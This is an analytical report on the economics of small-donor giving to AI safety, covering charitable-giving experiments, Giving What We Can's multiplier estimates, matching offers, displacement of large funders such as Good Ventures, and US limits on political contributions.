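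Later evidence is much weaker. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the comparison with about 1,000 people and found practically no difference. It also found signs that journals had favoured positive results. The donations in the study were hypothetical, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a single child's story probably matters less than fundraisers once thought.

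Donors' attachment to a favourite charity seems easier to demonstrate, and it need not stop them from giving to more effective ones. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) asked people to name a charity they cared about, then showed them one that experts rated as highly effective. Some participants had to choose between the two. Others could also split their donation equally, and this option raised the amount going to the effective charities by 76%.

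For example, suppose 100 people each have $100 to give, and 20 of them choose the effective charity when they cannot split their gift, so it receives $2,000. A 76% increase would bring that to $3,520, even if some of the original 20 now give half their money to a favourite. One explanation is that people get much of the satisfaction of supporting a favourite from giving it anything at all, so they lose little of that satisfaction by halving the gift.

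Caviola and Greene then offered to add money to the donation at a rate that rose with the share people gave to the effective charity. This increased effective giving by a further 55%. They built a website, Giving Multiplier, that uses both methods and invites donors to pay for other people's matches. The site raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months, and Moore lists it among the organisations that moved over $1 million in 2025.

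The experiments show that people will support an unfamiliar charity if they don't have to give up one they love. They are weaker evidence about giving to AI safety, where experts have no trial results to back up their advice. Donors who split a gift also haven't switched causes, because half of it still goes to their original favourite.

### Do people change cause?

*EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* provides the clearest evidence of people changing cause. About two-fifths of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. More than half of these people had moved away from global poverty, and more than half had moved towards the long-term future, which includes AI safety. This implies that at least a fifth of all respondents had moved towards the long-term future.

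This is a large shift in one direction, but the survey missed people who had left effective altruism. Someone who gave to malaria charities for years and ignored the arguments about AI may have had little reason to stay or to answer the movement's surveys. Respondents also had to remember what they once thought, and people who change their priorities do not always change their donations or jobs.

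Together, the surveys also show a shift towards AI. Global health led clearly in 2015 and was still the largest single cause in 2019, when climate change came second and AI third. *EA Survey* reports that global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity had the highest ratings in 2022. By 2024, AI risk had caught up with global health.

But each survey reached a different group of people. According to the 2019 analysis, a trend could come from people changing their minds, from new recruits with different priorities, or from some groups being more likely to respond. The number of people answering the questions on causes fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to 1,850 in 2024. If most of those who dropped out were less engaged, the average rating for AI would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

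Fundraisers hope that giving will lead to deeper involvement. A commenter from Ayuda Efectiva, a Spanish fundraising group, wrote under Effektiv Spenden's review that even more of its own donors had no previous knowledge of effective altruism. The commenter thought effective giving could be one of the main ways people enter the movement in rich countries where English is not the main language. That is plausible, but neither group has published figures on how many donors join the movement, or how many of those end up working on AI.

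### The case of Dario Amodei

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known example of someone who went from global health donations to AI. He was an early GiveWell donor and, as a student, took Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge, which was limited to fighting poverty in developing countries until 2014. He did AI safety research at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. Moore cites him as an example of someone who was part of the effective giving movement before becoming wealthy.

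If a giving campaign even slightly influenced such a career, the effect could far exceed the value of the person's early donations. That effect could also be harmful. Some people in AI safety think that companies such as Anthropic make the race to build powerful AI more dangerous. But it is unclear whether the pledge affected Amodei's choice of work. A scientist with his interests might have gone into AI anyway, and the same concern for doing good could explain both his donations and his later career.

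His case also cannot show how often this happens. People remember him because he became famous, while thousands of others took the pledge and kept giving to the same charities, or stopped giving. Of the roughly 11,000 people who have signed it, about one would have gone on to shape the field of AI if the rate were one in 10,000, and about 11 if it were one in 1,000. A single famous example fits either rate, although the higher rate would make the pledge ten times as valuable as a source of such people.

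Giving What We Can has found several pledgers who now give at least $1 million and say the pledge affects how much they donate. This is better evidence that pledges can matter to very rich people, but it concerns the size of their gifts, not whether they move towards AI safety. To measure such a move, researchers would have to follow a large group of new donors for years, including those who drift away, and compare them with similar people the campaign did not reach.

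### Is global health used to recruit people for AI?

Critics say that effective altruism uses global poverty to attract people and then steers them towards AI, which they often call a "bait and switch". In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that from the beginning the movement talked to the public and new recruits about poverty, while its core members were concerned with AI and existential risk.

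Some of the evidence fits this description. Highly engaged people favour AI more than newcomers do, many people who switched causes moved from poverty to the long-term future, and at least one fundraiser openly described giving as a gateway. A person who joined to help the poor could reasonably feel misled if they later learned that the organisers mainly hoped to recruit them for something else.

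However, people can change their minds because they hear a good argument. Respondents to the 2024 survey generally agreed that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities. Causation may also run the other way, because someone who already worries about AI has more reason to become deeply involved in a movement that spends so much on it. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

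The funding is also hard to reconcile with the idea that global health serves only to draw donors towards other causes. Global health received roughly $1 billion in 2025, about half of everything the network moved, and GiveWell funded no other cause. Even highly engaged survey respondents would spend almost 30% of resources on helping people in the near term. If Effektiv Spenden was trying to move its donors towards existential risk in 2021, it had little success.

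That reply is a better answer to criticism of how donations are used than to criticism of how people are recruited. A movement could spend every health donation as promised and still value its health campaigns mainly for the AI researchers they produce. Whether this is deceptive depends on what newcomers are told. The movement's current introductory material discusses AI risk at length, and Giving What We Can lets donors choose among causes. Gleiberman's criticism is strongest for the early years, when the 10% Pledge mentioned only poverty although some leading members of the movement already cared about AI.

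## Does a small-donor campaign add money that AI safety would not have had anyway?

Campaigns aimed at small donors probably raise more than they cost, but most of the money goes to causes other than AI safety. A campaign adds to AI safety's funding only if people give more because of it and large funders do not cut their grants by the same amount. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether campaigns increase giving, but almost none on whether large funders cut back in response.

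### Do campaigns make people give more?

Giving What We Can has published the most detailed estimates. It measures its work by a giving multiplier, the effective donations a fundraising organisation causes divided by what it spends. According to Giving What We Can's *Our impact*, an organisation with a multiplier below 1 could do more good by giving its budget directly to the charities. For 2025, Giving What We Can estimates that it produced $16 million of value for highly effective charities and cost its funders $2.3 million, a multiplier of 7.

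Giving What We Can takes credit for an amount equal to about a fifth of what donors and pledgers record with it each year. Some other organisations publish ratios without deducting gifts that would have been made anyway. Founders Pledge reports that it directed $16.90 to its recommended charities in 2025 for every $1 donated to it, which appears to include such gifts. If it caused a third of that giving, the figure would be about $5.60.

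### How $100,000 becomes $15,000

Giving What We Can expects the average person who takes the 10% Pledge to donate roughly $100,000 before retiring, and credits itself with about $15,000 of that. The figures below come from Whitfield's evaluation of 2023–2024. The 2025 evaluation changed much of the modelling but reached about the same two totals.

Whitfield starts with the pledgers who record their donations, who give an average of $8,491 a year. About 59% of pledgers record a donation in their first year. The share then drops quickly and levels off near 28%:

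share recording after t years = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

Over 35 years, from an average starting age of 30 to retirement at 65, the giving adds up to $88,199 per pledger. Whitfield then makes four adjustments, each with a best guess and a more sceptical value.

| Step | Best-guess adjustment | Amount left | Sceptical adjustment | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lifetime donations | – | $88,199 | – | $88,199 |
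| Add donations that nobody recorded | × 1.14 | $100,600 | × 1.00 | $88,199 |
| Discount later donations | 3.5% a year | $60,960 | 5% a year | $44,672 |
| Count only highly effective charities | × 0.77 | $47,192 | × 0.50 | $22,425 |
| Count only donations the organisation caused | × 0.33 | $15,446 | × 0.26 | $5,824 |

The last adjustment makes the largest proportional cut, about two-thirds, and has the weakest evidence. Giving What We Can asked pledgers how much they would have donated if they had never come across it. Few people can answer that accurately, and those who like the organisation may overstate its influence. Many did not answer, so Whitfield assumed that the organisation had half as much influence on them as on those who did, but admitted there was no strong reason to choose half.

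Large donors credit Giving What We Can with a smaller share of their giving. In one survey, respondents in the group with the smallest gifts, averaging $3,200 a year, attributed 68% of their giving to the organisation, compared with 41% in the group with the largest gifts, averaging $120,000. Each large donor still accounted for far more extra money, about $49,000 a year against $2,200. People without a pledge who gave around $53,000 attributed only 10% of their giving to the organisation.

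Whitfield found little or no sign that the organisation had influenced its very largest donors, and left their money out. This excluded four pledgers who gave more than $1 million a year on average, and about $20 million from people without a pledge who gave at least $140,000 in a year. Applying the average small donor's survey answer to these gifts would have credited the organisation with millions of dollars in donations that it probably did not cause. In *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1*, Whitfield (2025) therefore advises other fundraisers to weight survey answers by donation size.

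Other evaluations report similar or higher shares. Effektiv Spenden estimated that it caused 32% of the donations it handled in 2019–2022. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Effektiv Spenden's estimate also relied on asking donors what they would have done otherwise. No one seems to have run a randomised trial of a pledge campaign, in which some people receive the appeal and similar people do not.

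### Two ways to count a pledge

A pledge produces donations over decades, so an evaluator has to decide which year to count them in. Whitfield uses both a lifetime method, which counts everything that a year's new pledgers can be expected to give, and a realised method, which counts what all existing pledgers gave during the period, whenever they signed up.

For 2023–2024, the lifetime method gives $21.6 million, based on a net gain of 1,347 pledges at $15,446 each plus about $0.8 million for Trial Pledges. The realised method gives $19.3 million. It starts with $66.7 million of recorded donations, adjusts this to $58.9 million for missing records and less effective charities, and then counts only the organisation's estimated share. Whitfield averages the two results because adding them would count some donations twice.

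The rest of the calculation is short:

| Item, 2023–2024 | Best guess | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two pledge methods | $20.4M | $8.4M |
| Donations caused among people without a pledge | + $7.0M | + $3.1M |
| Good the staff could have done in other jobs | – $3.9M | – $7.9M |
| Net value | $23.5M | $3.7M |
| Spending | $3.9M | $3.9M |
| Multiplier | 6.0 | 0.9 |

The deduction for staff assumes that they could earn twice as much elsewhere and donate half of it. The sceptical estimate assumes four times as much. Whitfield regards 0.9 as a lower bound, because every pessimistic assumption would have to be right at once. The result still means that a loss was possible, though unlikely, in those two years.

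### Why the multiplier fell from 30 to 6

For 2020–2022, Giving What We Can estimated a multiplier of 30, or 9 on sceptical assumptions. Much of the later fall reflected real changes in spending and pledges. Average annual spending rose from about $760,000 to $2 million, partly because the organisation became legally independent, and new 10% Pledges fell from about 1,200 a year to 700. Whitfield calculates that the 2023–2024 multiplier would have been about 17 if spending had stayed at its earlier level.

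The rest came from better data and stricter rules. The earlier evaluation had assumed that average giving per pledger stayed level for life, because pledgers who kept recording donations gave more each year and made up for those who stopped. A reader replied with charts showing that the share of pledgers who recorded donations was still falling in the recent, larger groups. Two years later Whitfield dropped the assumption, which cut the estimated value of a pledge by about 35%. The new rules for very large donors also roughly halved the credit for gifts from people without a pledge.

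The 2025 evaluation found that people drop out even faster than Whitfield estimated, though those who stay give more over time. It also more than doubled the estimated value of a Trial Pledge, to $5,000, because people who try a smaller pledge first are much more likely to keep the full one.

The multiplier of 7 for 2025 is an average, so it doesn't show a new donor what an extra dollar would achieve. In comments on *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Whitfield (2026) says that GWWC aims for a multiplier of at least 5 on additional activities such as pledge stalls at conferences. One reader objected that it should keep expanding until the last dollar spent brings in only one more dollar. That would be right if every donation counted were equally valuable, but Whitfield replied that the evaluation only classifies charities as effective or not, so the multiplier is lower for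 anyone who thinks some of those causes matter much more than others.

### An outside estimate

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which researches causes and advises donors, predicted that each extra dollar spent on promoting pledges in 2025 would raise about $13 for GiveWell's top charities. Its calculation sheet, *GWWC Cost-Effectiveness*, now shows $10. CEARCH declined to be evaluated by Giving What We Can in 2024 to avoid a conflict of interest.

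CEARCH estimates a higher multiplier even though it values a new pledge at $8,659, compared with Giving What We Can's $15,000. It assumes that Giving What We Can causes a larger share of the giving, 45%, but it reduces the donations that pledgers report and adjusts for differences between effective charities. After discounting for time and for people who stop giving, it counts a pledge as equivalent to 8.4 years of donations.

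CEARCH also tries to estimate the value of the last dollars in the budget. It divides the budget into ten equal parts and assumes that the first produces ten units of value, the next nine, and so on down to one. The last three parts produce 6 of the 55 units, or 11% of the value for 30% of the cost.

The high multiplier depends on old costs. CEARCH used Giving What We Can's average spending in 2020–2022, about $0.7 million a year, but the actual cost in 2025 was $2.3 million. Its forecast of 1,095 new pledges was much more accurate, as the number of new pledges grew 24%, from about 900 to roughly 1,100. With the actual cost and CEARCH's estimate of the benefits, the average multiplier is nearly 9, close to Giving What We Can's own figure, and the multiplier for the last part of the budget is about 3.

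A multiplier of 3 would still justify the spending for someone who values all the causes that pledgers support. CEARCH used several of the same inputs as the organisation it was checking, including the donation records and some of the surveys, so its estimate is not fully independent.

### How much of this giving reaches AI safety?

Probably about a tenth or less of the money a small-donor campaign raises goes to AI safety. In 2020–2022, slightly more than 10% of the donations recorded with Giving What We Can went to "creating a better future", a category that included AI safety and other work on long-term risks. Another 20% or so went to several causes at once or to recipients that Giving What We Can could not classify.

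If 10% of the $16 million for 2025 went to work on these risks, that work received $1.6 million, less than the $2.3 million spent on the organisation. Leaving out the unclassified donations would raise the share to about 12.5% and the amount to $2 million. The campaign would raise more for these risks than it cost only if the share exceeded 14%. Interest in AI has grown since 2022, so the current share may be that high. But this category of risks includes more than AI safety, and an extra dollar spent on the campaign probably raises less than the average dollar spent.

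Giving What We Can tries to help donors with different values, so this is not a failure by its own standard. But if these figures are right, someone who cares only about AI safety would have little reason to fund its general campaign. They might do better with a campaign that recruits donors for AI safety alone. None of the public AI safety funds appears to have published an estimate of how much extra giving it causes, so nobody can say whether such a campaign has a multiplier above 1.

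Someone who expects the safety of advanced AI to be decided in the next few years should give later donations much less weight than the standard 3.5% discount does. Using Whitfield's figures for 2023–2024, about 30% of a pledge's credited value arrives in the first five years. That is roughly $4,700 of the $15,446, and a tenth of it is $470.

The multiplier also doesn't count money that moves between effective causes. If a campaign persuades someone to move $5,000 from malaria nets to AI safety research, the multiplier stays the same because both recipients count as effective, even though AI safety gains $5,000. The estimates could therefore understate how much a campaign adds to AI safety funding, but the survey evidence on changing causes is too weak to show by how much.

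### What do matching gifts add?

Researchers have tested matching offers more rigorously than pledge campaigns. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) worked with an American political charity that wrote to about 50,000 previous donors. The charity sent a third of them an ordinary appeal and offered the rest a match of $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar they gave.

The matching offer increased the share of people who donated from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the amount raised per letter from about $0.81 to $0.97, not counting the matching money. A more generous match made almost no further difference.

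How much a charity gains from a matching offer depends mainly on what the matcher would otherwise have done with the money. At these rates, 10,000 ordinary letters raise about $8,100, and 10,000 letters offering a one-to-one match raise $9,700 plus $9,700 from the matcher. The offer therefore adds $11,300 if the matcher would otherwise have kept the money or given it to another cause, but only $1,600 if the matcher would have given the charity the same sum anyway.

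A donation match gives a particular charity extra money if unclaimed matching funds would go elsewhere. Facebook's 2018 match did this for MIRI, because other charities would have received the money that MIRI's supporters claimed. Donors can check a match by asking the charity what happens to unclaimed funds.

A large gift may raise more from other donors if it is simply announced than if it is offered as a match. Huck and Rasul tested this in *Matched fundraising* (2011) by writing to opera-goers in Munich on behalf of a project for children. When the letter mentioned that a donor had already given €60,000, the average gift was about €132, compared with €74 for an ordinary letter. When the same money was offered as a one-to-one match, the average gift was about €92, not counting the match. Some people apparently let the match replace part of their own gift.

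Matches can also lead people to donate earlier or make them less willing to give later. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, studied students at the University of Zurich, which asked them each semester to contribute to two funds for fellow students. More students gave while a match was on offer, but participation fell afterwards, and the overall effect was negative.

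No comparable experiment seems to have been done with an AI safety charity. AI safety donors may respond differently from opera-goers or students, since many of them are used to asking what would have happened without a gift. Still, the experiments suggest that the total announced at the end of a matching drive is a poor guide to how much money the drive added.

### Do large funders then give less?

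Displacement can offset even a genuinely new donation, if a large funder notices it and gives the recipient less. The funder can then spend the money it saves on something else, so the value of the donation depends on both uses:

net value = g[(1 − d)v + d·w]

Here g is the gift, d is the share displaced, v is the value per dollar at the chosen project, and w is the value per dollar of the large funder's next-best use.

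Suppose someone gives $1,000 to a research group and v is 1, so the results are measured in units of the good that one dollar does at that group. The table compares a next-best use that is 60% as good with one the donor considers worthless.

| Share displaced (d) | Extra money for the group | Money freed for the large funder | Net value if w = 0.6 | Net value if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
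| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | $800 | $500 |
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 | $600 | $0 |

With full displacement, the group gains nothing, but the donor has still paid for something worth $600. How much the donor loses depends on how closely their priorities match the large funder's. A donor who cares only about AI safety would get no value from the gift if the funder spent the money it saved on another cause. If the funder keeps the money for later, w is the value of its future grants.

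The displaced share can also be negative, when a gift attracts money from others. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy matched gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund two for one. If it would otherwise have spent that money elsewhere, d was –2. With w at 0.6, a $1,000 gift was worth 1,000 × (3 – 1.2), or $1,800. That is more than an unmatched gift would be worth, but less than the $3,000 the offer might suggest. If Open Philanthropy's other grants had been as good as the fund's, the match would have added no value.

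### How Good Ventures tried to share the cost

Large funders can choose how much displacement they cause. GiveWell discussed this choice publicly in 2014 and 2015 because its research guided both Good Ventures and thousands of smaller donors. Karnofsky (2014), in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*, described two donors who are each willing to cover everything a charity needs. If one learns of the other's plan, that donor has a reason to give the charity nothing and spend the money on another cause they favour. Both may then hide their plans or wait for the other to act.

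Good Ventures was rich enough to fill the charities' most urgent funding gaps itself. But if it promised to do so, other donors would only be saving it money, and some might stop giving. If it held back to encourage them, the charities might end up with too little. As Karnofsky (2015) explained in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later*, GiveWell had recommended a compromise in which Good Ventures would cover about half of the most valuable gaps and leave the rest to other donors.

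Small donations are less likely to replace a large funder's money if that funder pays a fixed share of a charity's budget and sticks to it. Suppose a charity needs $20 million and a foundation will give $10 million whatever happens. An extra $1,000 from a small donor then adds $1,000 to the charity's budget, as long as the other $10 million hasn't been raised. But if the foundation would make up any shortfall, the gift only saves the foundation $1,000.

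Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, criticised the policy of partial funding. He argued that if a foundation could save lives at the price GiveWell quoted, it should not leave funding gaps open to influence other people's donations. GiveWell could answer that driving away thousands of donors by filling those gaps would also lead to more deaths in the long run. That answer depends on whether small donors would give less, and GiveWell had little direct evidence on that.

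The problem became less pressing as the charities' needs outgrew what Good Ventures was willing to spend on them. When neither Good Ventures nor other donors can fill the gap, each side's money adds to the other's. In AI safety, unlike in GiveWell's case, donors rarely see a published list of funding gaps that shows how much a large funder intends to cover. The 2023 match came closest, since Open Philanthropy said in advance how it would respond to each dollar, up to a limit.

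### What if all the funders acted as one?

*Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), written for Founders Pledge, models the extreme case of displacement. It treats impact-minded funders as a single agent with one budget and one ranking of projects. The agent funds projects from the best down until the money runs out. If an outsider pays for a project near the top, the agent moves the money it would have spent there to the best project still unfunded.

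In the formula, d is then 1 for every project the community would have funded anyway, and w is the value of the next project on the list. It makes no difference which of those projects a small donor picks, because gifts to an excellent research group and to a good one both end up paying for the same next project.

Under this model, a fundraising campaign is still worthwhile if each dollar spent on it brings in more than one dollar from people outside the community, after adjusting for the quality of the recipients and for what the staff could have earned and donated elsewhere. In one of Flynn-Do's examples, a group raises $10 for every $1 it spends. The staff adjustment multiplies this by 0.42 and the quality adjustment by 0.57, which leaves about $2.40. He warns that such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. He also assumes that the donors' money would otherwise have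 done almost no good.

Flynn-Do considers treating funders as a single agent a simplification. Funders disagree, don't all know about the same projects, and sometimes fail to react when a project gets money elsewhere. Some refuse to fund an organisation's whole budget, so gifts from other donors can allow them to give more. Early donations may also help a small organisation grow enough to use a larger grant.

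Displacement can be partial even when a funder responds perfectly. Suppose Yusuf, the evaluator in the S-process example, is working alone with $200,000. He would give the research lab about $133,000 and the policy group $67,000, at which point his score for both is about 4.7. If a small donor gives the lab $9,000 and Yusuf knows about it, he moves $4,000 of his own money from the lab to the policy group, so 44% of the donation is displaced. But if the donor shares Yusuf's opinions, they lose almost nothing, because another dollar does about as much good at either project.

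The single-agent model describes the better-informed part of AI safety, such as the funders who use Lightcone Commons, fairly well. It fits the whole field less well, because people disagree about whether some projects reduce the danger from AI or add to it. A donor who thinks a large funder's next grant would be harmful should make w negative. An otherwise good donation can then do harm overall, by freeing the funder's money for that grant.

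### What economists have found about crowding out

Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, in which a large grant reduces donations from the public. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used records from more than 8,000 American charities. They estimated that government grants reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value, so a $1,000 grant would leave a charity with only about $250 more than before.

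Almost all of this effect came from charities putting less effort into fundraising once they had a grant. Donors did not seem to be reading the accounts and deciding that a charity no longer needed them.

Something similar may have happened at MIRI, which held no public fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, after Open Philanthropy began to supply much of its budget. This is only one case, and large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 also reduced MIRI's need to raise money. But it suggests that AI safety could lose small donors because well-funded organisations stop looking for them.

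In Britain, by contrast, *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (2014) found that National Lottery grants did not reduce charities' other income overall. Andreoni, Payne and Smith compared charities that won grants with charities that applied and failed. The grants helped small charities most, and some of the benefits lasted for several years. Most AI safety organisations are small, so the British study may be the closer comparison.

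De Wit and Bekkers (2017) combined many such studies in *Government support and charitable donations*. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by about 64 cents on average. In studies of real donations, it raised them by about 6 cents. One likely reason is that people in an experiment know exactly what others have given, while ordinary donors rarely do.

A professional grantmaker may behave more like the people in the experiments, because it asks applicants about their budgets and other income. Small donors could therefore displace more of a large foundation's money than the results for ordinary donors suggest. None of these studies tested that directly, because they measured how the public and charities respond to a large grant, not how a large funder responds to many small gifts.

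### How much displacement is there in AI safety?

No published study seems to have measured how much small donations displace other funding, and the answer probably varies a good deal between recipients. Coefficient Giving is unlikely to change its three-year, $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI because someone gives the organization $1,000. If FAR.AI raised an extra $2 million from the public, though, Coefficient might offer less at renewal. Most small gifts may therefore displace nothing, while a few raise the total enough to change a large funder's decision, so the average displacement could still be substantial.

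Displacement should be lower for projects that large funders do not know about or will not support, and where a shortage of staff, not of money, limits a funder's grants. If Coefficient has too few people to investigate a project, a small donation to it does not replace a grant that Coefficient was about to make. If the donation goes to an existing Coefficient grantee, any money Coefficient saves may sit unspent until its staff find another use for it.

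A rough calculation combines the two tests. If $1 spent on a general giving campaign raises $7, and a tenth of that goes to work on catastrophic risks, those causes receive 70 cents. If half of that displaces other funding, and the displaced money goes to a use 60% as good, the 70 cents is worth 56 cents. If a quarter of the money raised went to these risks instead, it would be worth $1.40. The share that reaches the cause matters more here than displacement, which could lower the value by at most 40% if the displaced money's next use is still 60% as good.

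Funders could measure displacement with little extra work. Evaluators in the S-process already state how much each project should receive as its funding grows, so the organisers could run the simulation with and without the small donations and compare the grants. A foundation could write down its planned grant before it asks about other income, then record any change. Either check would replace a guess about d with a measurement, though neither would cover projects that never apply.

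## What can small donors pay for or change that large funders do not?

Small donors can do more per dollar than a large funder when they know a project firsthand, when the law caps what one person may give, or when a grant would have non-financial downsides for a large funder. They used to have an advantage in making tiny grants quickly, but they have mostly lost it because large funders now pay other organisations to do that. Individual donors have also sustained some work that the big foundations would not support, though many of the gifts that mattered were not small.

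### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

The clearest openings for small donors are in areas the largest funder avoids. In 2024 Good Ventures announced it was leaving a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one field it supported. It also stopped expanding into new causes. Its leaders felt they were supporting too many kinds of work to engage properly with each, and they hoped other donors would take over some of it.

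Good Ventures did not name the areas. On the EA Forum, the movement's main website for debate, one commenter in the discussion *An update from Good Ventures* listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and "digital minds" (the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, could no longer get grants either, although much of its work concerned AI risk. Good Ventures also would not support some conservative AI policy groups.

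Dustin Moskovitz said in the discussion that he was limited less by money than by "energy, attention, stress, political influence." For example, many people in San Francisco disliked his foundation for backing a controversial district attorney, though the only link was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that supported the man years later. Moskovitz had once suggested funding an independent grantmaker so that Good Ventures would not have to answer for each choice, but his staff convinced him that critics would blame Good Ventures anyway.

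Someone who gives $500 takes little reputational risk. Few people will ask them to defend a grantee's opinions, and their gift is unlikely to harm hundreds of other grantees. Large funders worry more about these risks. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its support for one researcher because of his public statements. The company that runs the fund's grant rounds also does not want to recommend money for work likely to inflame public debate about AI. Blunt campaigners and protest groups are probably the most likely to lose funding under such a policy, and so to need individual donors.

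But small donors could not have replaced all the money Good Ventures withdrew. If it withdrew 5% of a $500 million grant budget, that would be $25 million, more than twice what small donors probably gave to AI safety in 2025. Rethink Priorities studied the welfare of shrimp and insects, and another large funder, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, according to a forum thread titled *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures …*, while other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

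Some of the gaps did not last. In October 2025 Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider more right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case. A donor whose strategy relied on those gaps would have had to check whether they still existed.

### Are outside donors' best options two to five times better?

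In the same month, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, claimed in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the ones that only just seem worth making.

The article gives reasons for the claim but no calculation. Good Ventures turns down some excellent projects, which other donors can fund. Policy groups also need suitable backers, such as conservative donors for a conservative group or European donors for a group working on European policy. Many grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their income, so $1 from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about $1 more. Other funders may also notice things that Open Philanthropy misses. Open Philanthropy admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants,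 and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already supported some of that work.

The article's last reason is that AI safety as a whole is underfunded, especially compared with climate change. This is a reason to give to AI safety, but it does little to support the ratio, because a shortage across the whole field would make Good Ventures' own marginal grants valuable too.

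As with Open Philanthropy's 2023 match, the unlocked money counts for less than it seems to. Suppose an outside donor gives $1 to a group and Good Ventures adds $1 that it would otherwise have spent on a marginal grant. Let v be the good that a dollar does at the group, compared with a dollar of that marginal grant. The group gains $2, and the marginal grant loses $1:

value of the outside dollar = 2v – 1

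The outside dollar is worth 2 only if the group is one and a half times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, and worth 5 only if the group is three times as good. The claim therefore depends on there being projects much better than Good Ventures' marginal grants but still short of money.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours found some evidence of this as an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), he guessed that groups in the areas Good Ventures had left had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that these groups had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. If so, their projects that narrowly missed a grant would have done 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as projects that narrowly missed one elsewhere.

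Todd's range overlaps with the lower part of Open Philanthropy's, though both ranges are judgements by people close to the grants. The advantage has probably shrunk since then. Good Ventures has reopened some areas, and Moskovitz now also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators have different tastes. Money also wasn't the main shortage in every neglected area. Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff said they had donors willing to pay for right-of-centre work but found few proposals good enough.

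Open Philanthropy offered its tailored lists of projects to people giving at least $250,000 a year, so small donors could not get them. Small donors can still support groups that the largest funder avoids, but they have to work out for themselves which of those groups are good.

### Personal knowledge, small sums and speed

Todd suggests that smaller donors act as "angel donors", who find promising people early and pass the successes on to larger funders. Open Philanthropy had too few staff to notice every new organisation with a budget below $250,000, or to respond quickly to every individual who needed money. A donor who had worked with an applicant might already know most of what a grantmaker would take weeks to learn.

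People who use a service may also understand its value better than a foundation does. In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure collected statements from LessWrong readers who had donated. One reader, who gave $5,000, largely credited the site for their move from academic mathematics into AI safety research. Another, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gave $3,000, an amount he chose so that LessWrong would be reasonably well funded if all its users did the same.

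However, donors who know a project personally also tend to be loyal to the people behind it. One of Lightcone's strongest supporters disclosed that he sat on the board of its former parent organisation and had long relationships with everyone involved. Greenblatt said he gave mainly for cooperative reasons. He thought money beyond the roughly $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. A foundation's staff may know less about a project, but they can compare it with many others.

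A donor who controls little of the field's money can specialise. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) describes how one person gave away about $360,000 after selling OpenAI shares, along with $100,000 of Manifund's money. The donor stopped trying to act on behalf of the whole AI safety community and instead backed projects that they found unusually exciting. These sums are larger than a small donor's, but the reasoning applies even better to someone with $1,000, who doesn't have to build a balanced portfolio because other people's money already covers the rest of the field.

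Large funders now have a way to make very small grants. BlueDot Impact, the training organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year, according to Manifund. The average grant was about $7,200. The total is not far below what small donors probably gave to the whole field in 2025.

BlueDot also makes grants quickly. Applying for one of its Rapid Grants, which go up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes, and the average decision takes five days. People changing careers can get up to $200,000, with an average wait of 12 days. New projects can get between $20,000 and $200,000 in about four weeks, and BlueDot offers to introduce them to larger funders. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career grant programme over to BlueDot.

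A friend can still send money the same afternoon, but few projects will fail because they had to wait five days. Small donors' remaining advantage is that they can support work that would embarrass larger funders. If critics trace every grant to its original source, as Moskovitz's staff warned, BlueDot may have to avoid some of the same projects as its backers.

### Gifts to political candidates

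Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, and US law limits how much any individual, however rich, can give a candidate. For the 2025–2026 elections, the federal limit was $3,500 per election. Primary and general elections count separately, so one person could give a candidate up to $7,000. The limit changes with inflation every two years, and the next adjustment is due in early 2027.

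Because each person can give a campaign only a limited amount, the number of donors matters far more than it does in charity. A billionaire who admires a candidate's position on AI can give the campaign at most $7,000, while 300 people who each give the maximum can provide $2.1 million. Seventy people giving $100 each can match the billionaire's gift, whereas in charity their $7,000 would be tiny compared with a large foundation's grant.

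Rich donors can also give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a group that campaigns for or against candidates without coordinating with them. But a candidate cannot decide how a super PAC spends its money. A dollar given directly to a candidate also buys more advertising, since broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election.

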